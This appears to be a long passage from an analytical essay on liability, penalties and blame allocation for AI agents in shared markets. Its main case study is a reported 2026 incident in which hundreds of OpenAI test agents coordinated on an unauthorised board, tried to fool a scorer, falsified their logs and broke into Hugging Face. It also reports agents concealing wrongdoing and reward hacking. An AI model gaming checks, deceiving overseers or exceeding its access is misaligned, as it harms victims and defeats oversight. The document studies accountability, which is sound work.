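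Part of the problem was that agents at three of the six sizes tended to punish those who contributed more, although the largest model punished low contributors. Teo also found that the models did not adjust their play based on earlier rounds, and an agent that plays this way cannot learn from a penalty of any size. The study is a working draft on one family of fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about more capable ones.

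Other models have erred in the opposite direction. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the models punished unfair splits more often than humans did and were less sensitive to the cost of punishing. Their punishments increased sharply when a 15–15 split became 16–14, then barely rose as the split became more unfair. Market designers should therefore be cautious about letting agents set one another's penalties. In the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, programs with fixed thresholds set the penalties instead.

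### Can liability discipline a model?

In the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, Inyoung Cheong argues that liability "cannot discipline models directly". Suppose the seller of a house asks an estate agent to describe it as well maintained despite a crack. A human agent may refuse because she fears losing her licence or being sued by the buyers. A model with safety training may refuse because its rules forbid fraud, and a model without that training would write the description. On this view, AI agents have no assets, freedom or reputation they want to protect, so any improvement has to come through the companies that provide them.

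Arbel, Goldstein and Salib hold nearly the opposite view, since their A-corp relies on agents protecting the resources they need for their goals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* reports an earlier version of this argument, in which Salib and Goldstein reason that AI systems without property have nothing to lose and that property rights would make it possible to deter them.

The experiments contradict Cheong's claim, taken literally. In the simulated market, nobody retrained the models or changed their objective between rounds, yet they behaved differently once they faced notices and fines. Gemini broke the purchasing rule when the fine was small and obeyed it when the fine was large.

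But the prompts supplied the motive by telling the market agents to maximise profit and the purchasing agents to watch costs. The results support the narrower claim that an agent pursuing a financial goal will often avoid a cost it can see. They don't show that agents have lasting goals of their own that a court could threaten, as thick identity requires. A deadline was also enough to make the purchasing agents ignore the rule.

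Agents outside such games may not act as if they answer to their owners. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. The paper concludes that agents try to satisfy competing social cues and do not reliably act as though accountable to the owner. A fine on the owner would have influenced that agent only if it had connected the request with the owner's loss.

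Simulations of people are even weaker evidence. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the researchers raised the perceived severity of punishment. The model was playing the inhabitants of a country, so the result may only show that it has learned how people respond to punishment.

Giving agents stronger interests of their own might make penalties more effective, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that this could backfire. An agent that values its own money may have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. It would be safer to use a goal the agent already has, for example by reducing the budget for its current job after a breach.

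All these games are much simpler than a real market. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that experiments on competing agents often use only two agents and a fixed protocol. The agents in these games also could not move money, rename themselves or alter the evidence. More capable agents might calculate the cost of a fine more accurately, but they would also be better at evading it.

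### Penalties aimed at the owner

If agents respond unreliably, a market can aim its penalties at people. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a system that links every agent to a human owner who bears liability. The "logic monopoly" of the title is an agent's power to plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan divides these jobs among three branches, as a constitution divides a government:

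1. Legislation sets the task's limits and writes them into smart contracts.
2. Execution carries out the task within those limits, on secure hardware that can prove which software ran.
3. Adjudication checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and sends hard cases to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs on blockchain software.

After a breach, enforcement agents collect the records, the system takes some or all of the agent's stake and suspends its payments, and the legislative branch can change the rules for everyone. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a similar separation of powers and states that penalties should fall on the human principal. The principal loses the stake, earns less because the agent's reputation falls, or can no longer use the agent because the system freezes it.

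This design does not depend on agents caring about anything. Much of its protection would come from the check before release, which would work even without penalties. In the three-firm case, an adjudicator could have stopped the deletion if it had known who owned the files. But Ruan illustrates the system only with a hypothetical cross-border payment, so there is no evidence yet on how owners would respond. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a foundation whose design relies on its own digital token.

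Owners could greatly increase compliance by changing models. Across all the wordings and fines in Okamoto and colleagues' basic experiment, the worst model complied 43.5 per cent of the time and the best 89.5 per cent. But an owner would have a financial reason to switch only if the expected fine were more than the $2,400 that each breach saves, so penalties still need to be adequate when they are aimed at owners.

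Owners can also respond in ways that protect only themselves. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers may discard logs, keep records in separate silos, or split a system among several companies and countries. The paper adds that even a well-meaning provider may not know how to stop a model from misbehaving. It gives the example of a literary agency that fears defamation suits and monitors its AI agent closely but still can't make it reliable.

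*Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that loss of reputation deters less when an agent can return quickly under a new name and no identifiable principal bears other consequences. Suppose the name of C's agent is worth $40,000 in future business. If C can establish a new name for $1,000 and recover $30,000 of that business, losing the old name costs C only $11,000.

### Learning to hide harm

Penalties depend on detection, so they can give agents a reason to hide breaches. Suppose an agent gains $2,000 for its operator by breaking a rule, and the market detects half of all open breaches. The agent can spend $200 to hide the breach, which reduces the chance of detection to 10 per cent. With a penalty of S dollars, an open breach is worth 2,000 − 0.5S on average and a hidden one is worth 1,800 − 0.1S.

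| Penalty | Value of an open breach | Value of a hidden breach | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $1,800 | $1,760 | Break the rule openly |
| $5,000 | −$500 | $1,300 | Break the rule and hide it |
| $20,000 | −$8,000 | −$200 | Obey |

Any penalty above $4,000 would be enough to deter the breach if the agent couldn't hide it. Because the agent can hide it, the penalty has to exceed $18,000, and anything between $500 and $18,000 encourages the agent to do so.

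Retraining could produce the same behaviour without the agent having to work this out for itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models to maximise profit minus penalties, or to imitate runs that complied with the rules, but they have not tested either method. Under the first, an undetected breach earns a higher reward than obedience. Under the second, runs with undetected breaches would count as compliant, and the model would learn to copy them. Mistaken findings of fault would also train the model to avoid harmless conduct.

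Selection has this weakness too. Suppose a market starts with 100 obedient agents, 100 that break rules openly and 100 that hide their breaches, and each month it removes the rule-breakers caught at the rates above. After five months, it has all 100 obedient agents, about three open rule-breakers and 59 that hide their breaches. The number of rule-breakers has fallen by more than two-thirds, but about 95 per cent of those left are the ones that hide.

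Markets that reward wealth may favour such agents even more strongly. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024 where agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay for running costs and create successors. Some lines of agents died out, and observers recorded opportunistic exploitation of the platform's rules. Ruan cites a 2025 simulation, La Serenissima, in which 31.4 per cent of agents behaved deceptively during crises and gained wealth more than three times as fast as honest ones. Ruan attributes this to a lack of enforcement, but enforcement that catches only clumsy deception would leave skilful deceivers with less competition.

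There is little direct evidence that penalties teach language models to hide harm. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 breaches of the purchasing rule and found that the agent mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of them. In the other 4 per cent, it recommended the supplier on price, quality or delivery without mentioning the rule. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little reason to hide anything, since the fine depended on a random audit and not on what they told the employee. They may also have left out the rule without intending to hide the breach.

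A model may behave differently when disclosure has bad consequences for it. In a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, summarised by Okamoto and colleagues, GPT-4 acted as a trading agent under pressure to perform. It made an illegal insider trade and then concealed its reasoning from its manager. Strong instructions not to do this reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. The test used an old model and did not vary the penalty, so it shows that a model can conceal wrongdoing, but not that a larger fine would make it do so more often.

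An agent's explanation is poor evidence of whether a penalty changed its conduct. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion between different models, treats the models' written plans only as descriptions, because earlier research found that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A regime that reduced penalties for agents with convincing explanations would reward them for their explanations as much as for their conduct.

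Better logs deter hidden breaches more cheaply than larger fines do. If an outside company keeps the records and the chance of catching a hidden breach rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the penalty needed in the example falls from $18,000 to $4,500. A market's rules can also count a missing log as a breach, as in the verifiable insurance scheme of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, so that an agent gains nothing by deleting the evidence.

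The market could also charge less for harm that an agent reports itself. If the full penalty is $5,000, an agent that hides an accident can expect to lose $700, which is $200 for hiding it plus $500 for a 10 per cent chance of the penalty. It therefore gains by reporting only if the reduced charge is below $700. A charge that low would not deter a deliberate breach worth $2,000, so the discount should cover accidents only. The operator would still owe the victim compensation, so it might instruct its agent not to report accidents unless the market also penalised that instruction.

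## Finding the agents at fault: the Hugging Face breach

A discount for reported accidents, like any other penalty, is useful only if market participants can tell which agent caused the harm. That is hard when three firms' agents work in a chain, and much harder when hundreds of agents are involved. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

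The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents went on to join the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. OpenAI's own report gave no figure for the number of agents in the attack, but the company accepted the figure of about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking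 incident* (2026).

Many of the agents had a task that nobody could solve. OpenAI states in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for a way to cheat and within hours found one that would have worked. They didn't use it because they believed the scoring program would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to fool one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The attack went far beyond what their instructions allowed, as many of them noted in their written reasoning before they joined it.

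### Who did what

The records are good enough to separate several roles.

| Agent | What it did | Who else might have done it |
|---|---|---|
| The board's founder | Opened the main message board and later started the search for access to Hugging Face | Other agents had opened a smaller board five hours earlier |
| Its successor | Took over the founder's work and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active | Many agents were already working on the same projects |
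| The agent that found the way in | Found working Hugging Face credentials, then a way to extract data | Other agents were looking, and at least one soon repeated the method |
| The main coordinator of the attack | Gained deeper access and gave other agents their jobs | Hundreds of agents were trying to gain the same access |

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

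OpenAI's report describes an attempt to steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Both motives were common. When software tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, so most can't be excused on the grounds that they were following orders.

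### Three ways to divide the blame

Lawyers usually begin with but-for causation. An act caused a harm, on this test, if the harm would not have happened without it.

The but-for test identifies too many causes of the breach. The agents might never have reached Hugging Face if every task had been solvable, if a supplier's software had had no flaws, if Hugging Face's users had not left credentials exposed online, or if OpenAI had not restarted its tests on 7 July. The test also identifies too few causes, because another agent could probably have taken the place of almost any of the 700. On 9 July, for example, two agents independently gained the same unauthorised access to the system around their test environment. If either one's access was enough for what followed, neither agent was a but-for cause of it.

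Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on that agent. In a committee that votes 6–5, the result depends on each of the six winners, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other members would have to switch before one vote mattered, and each member has a degree of 1/6. Two agents that each did enough to cause the harm have a degree of 1/2.

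Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent could expect given what it knew. If firm C's agent had reason to think there was a 10 per cent chance that the old files belonged to an outsider, and would be fully responsible if they did, its blame for deleting them is 0.1. A market could use this number to tell a reckless deletion from an unlucky one, if it could establish what the agent had reason to think.

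Degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1, so they can't divide a bill directly. If correcting any one of the mistakes by A, B and C would have saved the records, each of the three has a degree of 1.

Shapley values do add up to the whole loss. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and they can divide a loss in the same way. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and the agent whose arrival completes the conditions for the harm is charged with all of it. An agent's Shapley value is its average charge over every possible order of joining.

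Suppose a harm needs agent A and at least one of two copies of agent B. There are six orders.

| Order of joining | Agent that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | B1 |
| A, B2, B1 | B2 |
| B1, A, B2 | A |
| B1, B2, A | A |
| B2, A, B1 | A |
| B2, B1, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six possible orders, so its share is 2/3. Each copy of B does so in one order and gets 1/6.

In the three-firm case, if all three mistakes were necessary for the harm, each firm's share would be a third, not the 20, 30 and 50 per cent assumed earlier. Those figures measured carelessness, whereas a Shapley value measures only how much the harm depended on each party. Under several liability each firm would owe $33,333. A would pay in full, B would pay $30,000 and C $10,000, so the victim would recover $73,333. This is more than before only because part of the liability has moved from the poorest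 firm to the richest.

Shapley values should therefore come after a finding of fault. An agent that accurately answered an innocent question may have been necessary to the breach, but it would be absurd to charge its operator for that.

### A discount for running more copies

If there are n copies of B and any one of them is enough alongside A, then A completes the harm unless it joins first. That happens in one of every n + 1 orders, so A's share is n/(n + 1) and the copies of B together have 1/(n + 1). B's operator therefore pays $100,000/(n + 1) of a $100,000 loss, which is less the more copies it runs.

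| Copies of B | A's operator pays | B's operator pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| 9 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| 99 | $99,000 | $1,000 |

Each extra copy makes the other copies less necessary, while A stays indispensable. The arithmetic is right, but it's a bad way to set a bill, because A's agent did the same thing in every row and B's operator did more.

Copies count only if they took part in the wrong, so an operator can't reduce its share by adding well-behaved ones. But copies with the same model and the same instructions are likely to go wrong together. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance per job that every copy of B goes wrong, and that A's agent always does its part. B's operator then expects to pay $500 per job with one copy and $100 with nine. An operator that runs nine copies for speed would get this reduction even if it didn't intend to.

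The simplest remedy is to treat all of one operator's copies as one party. A and B then owe half each, however many copies there are. Guillermo Owen's 1977 version of the Shapley value formalizes this by dividing the loss first among groups, then among the members of each group. Two copies of B would owe 1/4 each instead of 1/6.

Grouping also corrects the opposite distortion. If the harm needs A and two different agents that B runs, ordinary Shapley values charge B two-thirds, while grouping brings B's share back to a half. Splitting a job between agents with narrow permissions is good security practice, and an operator shouldn't be charged more for it.

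The market then has to decide what counts as a group. As with A-corps, the rule has to treat separate companies with a common owner as one group. Two unrelated firms that rent the same model are a harder case. If each runs one copy of B, grouping by model raises each firm's share from 1/6 to 1/4, even though neither could control the other's copy. It seems better to group operators by common control and to give the model's developer its own share when a weakness in the model made the copies fail together. Thick identity would group agents by their goals, which are much harder to check than their ownership.

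Chockler and Halpern's measure happens to avoid the discount in this example. Each of n copies has a degree of responsibility of 1/n, so B's copies always total 1, the same as A. A market could add up the degrees for each operator and divide the loss in proportion. It would still need to group agents, though, because B's total would rise to 2 if both of its agents were necessary for the harm.

None of these methods could produce precise shares for the breach. With 700 agents, the number of possible orders has more than 1,600 digits. A computer can estimate the average from a random sample of orders, but somebody must still judge at what point in each order the breach would have happened. Rerunning the agents could provide some evidence, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

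### How well software finds the agent at fault

A market with thousands of disputes a day would have to automate most of this work. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding which agent and which step caused a multi-agent system to fail.

The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people have marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best method in the paper identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

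Methods improved within months. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) applied the but-for test of causation by having a language model propose a correction to a suspect step and then predict whether the job would have succeeded with it. It found the step at fault in 47.5 per cent of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29.3 per cent of those from hand-built ones. Models have become much more capable since then, so the method would probably score higher now.

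At this level of accuracy, penalties would have to be larger and would often miss the agent at fault. The $2,000 precaution in the earlier examples needed a bond of at least $50,000 if the market always identified the right operator. If the market identifies the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time, the minimum bond is about $93,000, and nearly half of all failures are traced to the wrong agent or to none. If the rules penalise an operator only when the software finds the exact step, which it does 29.3 per cent of the time, the minimum is about $171,000.

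The benchmark's definition of the culprit also suits debugging better than liability. The culprit is the agent that made the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the example with two copies of B, correcting either copy alone changes nothing, so only A counts as the culprit.

The investigation at OpenAI shows how software performs in a real case. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents used an estimated $400,000 of computing in six days.

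This worked well for establishing who wrote each message. To test their records, the investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

Explaining what the activity meant was much harder. One of the analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The people made mistakes too, such as thinking until their third visit that the name of the most active organiser referred to a phase of a project.

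The investigation also had a conflict of interest. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about the rest, though they noticed no specific lie. A market could reduce this risk by never letting a model judge a dispute that involves its own copies, but models from different companies might share some blind spots.

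### Evidence that the agents had altered

Who&When's logs record honest failures, but in the breach some agents worked out how to make their records show one action while they carried out another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All of these were small, obvious tests, but a careful falsification would have been harder to find, and their software missed one by the board's founder. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

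Where the investigators saw the agents reasoning about tampering, the reasoning was about the automated scorer, not human readers. This matters for a liability regime that uses an automated judge, because these agents were trying to fool one.

Names on the board were no more secure. On 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally posting as another and setting off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published a key, but they had signed only 429 of more than 70,000 messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

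A market can do better by requiring signatures from the start and keeping the logs where the agents can't reach them. A signature shows which key approved a message, but not whether the agent holding that key was under someone else's influence, as nearly every agent on this board was.

### One developer, one bill

OpenAI had trained both models, launched every agent and designed the conditions of the test. Any division of the loss among the agents would have moved money from OpenAI to OpenAI. Whatever Hugging Face might claim in court, it had no need to know which of the 700 had done the damage. (The company had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and its chief executive later saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.)

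Blame mattered instead for repair, and even there OpenAI did not act agent by agent. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and two days later it stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. For this purpose it treated all the copies as one party. Penalising the founder alone would have achieved nothing, because when its budget ran low it had passed its notes to another agent with the same task, and the work continued.

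Even shutting down a whole model might not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system. Repair therefore has to cover both the agents and anything they built or stored.

OpenAI's more useful findings concern training. It had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of a task. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and their unauthorised messages to one another became more serious. The model had also been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, qualities that stop being useful when the task is impossible and the other agents are cheating.

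In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software in OpenAI's products could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards had been deliberately left out of the evaluation. The size of the reduction suggests that the operator's choices mattered far more than the differences between agents.

OpenAI also had warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. The company's own timeline is fairly damaging:

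- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a similar board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal system. They took it offline and made repairs.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the message board meant.
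- On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July.

OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company is a much stronger candidate for least-cost avoider than any agent. Pausing the test on 27 June would have caused some delay.

Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards were adequate. These questions bear most directly on OpenAI's own fault, and the public has only the company's account of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, including how training and deployment produced the agents' motives. An internal regime could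 make such records and investigations a condition of membership.

### If several firms had run the agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent in the system. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can act on the whole system alone. In the third, the agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs. The breach began in the first setting, so OpenAI could stop every agent and read every log. In the second setting, each firm could stop only its own agents.

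The loss would also need to be divided. Suppose, for illustration, that three firms had run the 700 agents and the loss was $10 million. Firm P's 70 agents set up the board and organised the work, Firm Q's 70 agents found the way in, and Firm R's 560 agents joined once the way was open. The breach required both P's and Q's agents. Without R's agents, the loss would have been $4 million.

| Firm | Share by number of agents | Shapley share | Loss that would not have happened without it |
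|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Q | $1 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| R | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million |

The last column adds up to $26 million, so it can't be used to set what each party owes. Counting agents is easy but assigns too little of the blame to the organisers. The Shapley shares best match what happened, and they already treat each firm's agents as one party. But they depend on the $4 million figure, which describes an attack that never happened. R would call an expert to testify that P and Q could have done $9 million of damage alone.

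Joint and several liability would spare the victim this argument and leave the firms to argue over their Shapley shares afterwards. The case for it is strong when agents knowingly join a common effort, as most of these did. It is weaker for a firm whose agent only answered a technical question on the board, so a market would need a threshold for what counts as taking part.

Evidence would also be scarcer. OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, but it let them publish only 30 excerpts verbatim, to protect its intellectual property. Three competing firms would each have to show such records to an investigator who was also examining their rivals, and each would know that a missing log might save it several million dollars. Presuming fault when a log is missing would help, as long as the firms agree to that rule before they know which of them it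 will hurt.

If P, Q and R had all rented the same model from one developer, the developer's training of that model might have been the most important cause. The firms could hardly have known that the model had learned to use improvised message boards. A regime that binds only operators would divide the whole loss among P, Q and R and leave out the developer, which was best placed to prevent the next loss.

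### Can a chain of responsibility have no end?

These methods all assume that a careful enough investigation would find an answer. Burgess (2026) doubts this in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He relies on promise theory, a framework first developed to model autonomous software, in which an agent is anything that acts independently, such as a person or a program. Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself."

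From this Burgess derives the Downstream Principle. Someone who throws a ball can't make another person catch it, so the catch is the catcher's decision. In the same way, whoever receives an offer, an instruction or a result is responsible for accepting it. He applies this to an AI agent step by step:

1. The language model is responsible for accepting a prompt and answering it.
2. The agent, meaning the software around the model, is responsible for accepting the answer and acting on it.
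3. A tool is responsible for allowing the agent's request.
4. The agent is responsible for accepting or rejecting what the tool returns.

The steps then repeat, so responsibility forms a loop. Burgess gives the agent ultimate responsibility for protecting its user and cleaning up after harm to third parties, its owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and its user final responsibility for having used the system at all. He concludes that there may be "no unique and logical end to a chain of responsibility", because the parties share no single set of axioms from which to derive one. An investigation might find one culprit, but he thinks a compromise among several is more likely.

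This describes the message board rather well. Agents sent one another hundreds of assignments that nobody could enforce. One agent stayed out, so refusal was possible. On Burgess's principle, each of the 700 agents is responsible for joining, no matter who invited it.

The principle is much less convincing as a rule for deciding who pays. Hugging Face's servers were also downstream and accepted what the agents sent, so a literal reading of the third step makes them responsible for letting the agents in. But a server with an unknown flaw hasn't chosen to let anyone in, and being able to refuse a request is different from having a duty to refuse it. The principle also lets organisers off too easily. Some agents on the board pressed others to ruin their own chances of success for the group's benefit, and one reminded a reluctant agent of its commitment. Whoever runs an agent that recruits others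 in this way should be held responsible for the recruiting.

Burgess allows for some of this. He accepts that negligent policies for making or accepting offers could shift the balance of blame. He also thinks that people can still locate a failure if the agents' promises are detailed enough and stay fixed. The signed obligations in RAILS are meant to achieve something similar. The breach shows why this matters, because the agents on the board made up their commitments as they went along.

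He also asks whether anyone would hold every version of a machine responsible for what one of them did. For punishment, the answer may well be no. But treating an operator's copies as one party only stops the operator from paying less because several copies misbehaved instead of one, and doesn't accuse the copies that behaved well.

If a chain has no natural end, a market can set one by rule. It could require the operator whose agent did the damage to pay the victim first, up to the amount of the bond or insurance it had to provide before joining. That operator could then claim from the firms whose agents supplied the access, the instructions or the model. In the three-firm case, C would pay first, which works only if someone richer than C backs the payment.

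## What courts and legislatures will recognise

When firm C joined the market, it promised the other members that it would follow the rule that makes it pay first. A court would normally hold C to that promise if A or B sued. The owner of the deleted records never agreed to the rule, so it can ignore the order of payment and sue A, B, C and the model's developer together.

Public authorities are outsiders too. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue over the July breach, according to an August 2026 explainer in the Cyprus Mail, but the State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. Even if OpenAI and Hugging Face had belonged to one market and settled the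 whole loss under its rules, California could still have sued.

### Who has to sign the rules

Because an agent is not a legal person, its acceptance of a market's rules commits its operator or nobody.

Courts have long enforced contracts that machines helped to make. An article in Solicitors Journal gives the example of *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), in which a motorist made a contract with a car park's owner by taking a ticket from an automatic barrier. The owner relied on a notice inside the car park that excluded liability for injuries, but lost because the English Court of Appeal held that the motorist had not had fair warning of it before making the contract. A market that admits an outsider's agent before showing it the rules would have the same problem enforcing them.

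In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), one program sold cryptocurrency to another at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. The exchange argued that the trades should be reversed because the seller must have known of the mistake. The majority considered what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program. They found that he had known of no mistake and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have considered whether any reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error.

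IMDA's working group thinks the majority's test may be hard to apply to agents that run on language models, because these agents make choices no programmer considered. The dissent's approach would leave traders unsure which deals will stand. A market can avoid the dispute by having operators sign a rule in advance, such as one that cancels any trade at more than twice the going price if a member objects within an hour.

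### Blaming the software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case of the bereaved passenger, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. If the argument had succeeded, the passenger would have had a claim only against a program that owned nothing. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

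Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by blaming the technology itself. The Cyprus Mail notes that other defences remain, including that the company's conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. So if the market found that C's agent alone caused the deletion, C could not use that finding as a defence in California. A finding that B's agent had passed on too much access would help C more, because it implicates another company.

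A victim of a break-in might also rely on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program acts without a human. Most victims will have to prove negligence instead. On 5 August 2026 an American appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent acting on its own.

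### English law after the July 2026 statement

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest recent account of how an existing legal system would treat these claims. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published the final statement on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, and it covers only unintended harm.

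According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement's main conclusion is that English law can generally deal with AI without a special liability regime. Contract will usually settle losses between firms in a supply chain, and negligence will cover most of the rest. This helps an internal regime, which is itself a contract. But Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that the statement excludes the question of how AI forms contracts, so it doesn't help a market in which the agents sign the contracts.

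The statement rules out vicarious liability, one of the models that such a market might copy. An employer is vicariously liable only for a person who is also liable, and an AI system is not a person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. A market can still adopt vicarious liability among its members, as long as they understand that an English court would not apply the same rule to an outsider's claim.

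Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that certain duties are non-delegable, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that uses a defective diagnostic tool is therefore likely to be liable even if it chose the tool carefully. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's *New tech old law part 2* (2026) adds that the hospital could then seek a contribution from the developer, unless their contract prevents it. These duties are rare, and a firm that deletes old files probably doesn't owe one.

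According to the statement, it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable when a customer uses the model in an unforeseeable or badly tested way, or when a criminal misuses it. The statement compares them with a knife manufacturer, who isn't normally liable for a stabbing.

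The final version also discusses harm with many causes. In its example, two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. The but-for test might still work with only two plants, since the river might have stayed below the threshold if either one had not discharged. But if there were ten plants and any six would have been enough, no single plant would be necessary or sufficient, and each operator could argue that the harm would have happened anyway. English courts can hold a party liable in such cases if its breach of duty "materially contributed" to the damage, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why they could not do the same in cases involving AI.

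This would help a victim of several firms' agents acting together, as on the message board in July, where almost any agent could have been replaced by another. But it establishes only that a firm is liable. The firms would still have to divide the liability among themselves, and an internal rule on grouping copies or counting agents would be useful for that.

Under the statement, some victims get no compensation. Strict liability for defective products in England covers AI only when it is part of a physical product such as a robot. Otherwise, if nobody was at fault, victims bear the loss themselves. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the restriction to physical products. A market could improve on the law by letting its fund pay for harm that no member could have prevented.

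### An agent that hacked a server

IMDA's group tested similar principles on a hypothetical case. Alice uses an agent from Company Y as a personal assistant. She keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

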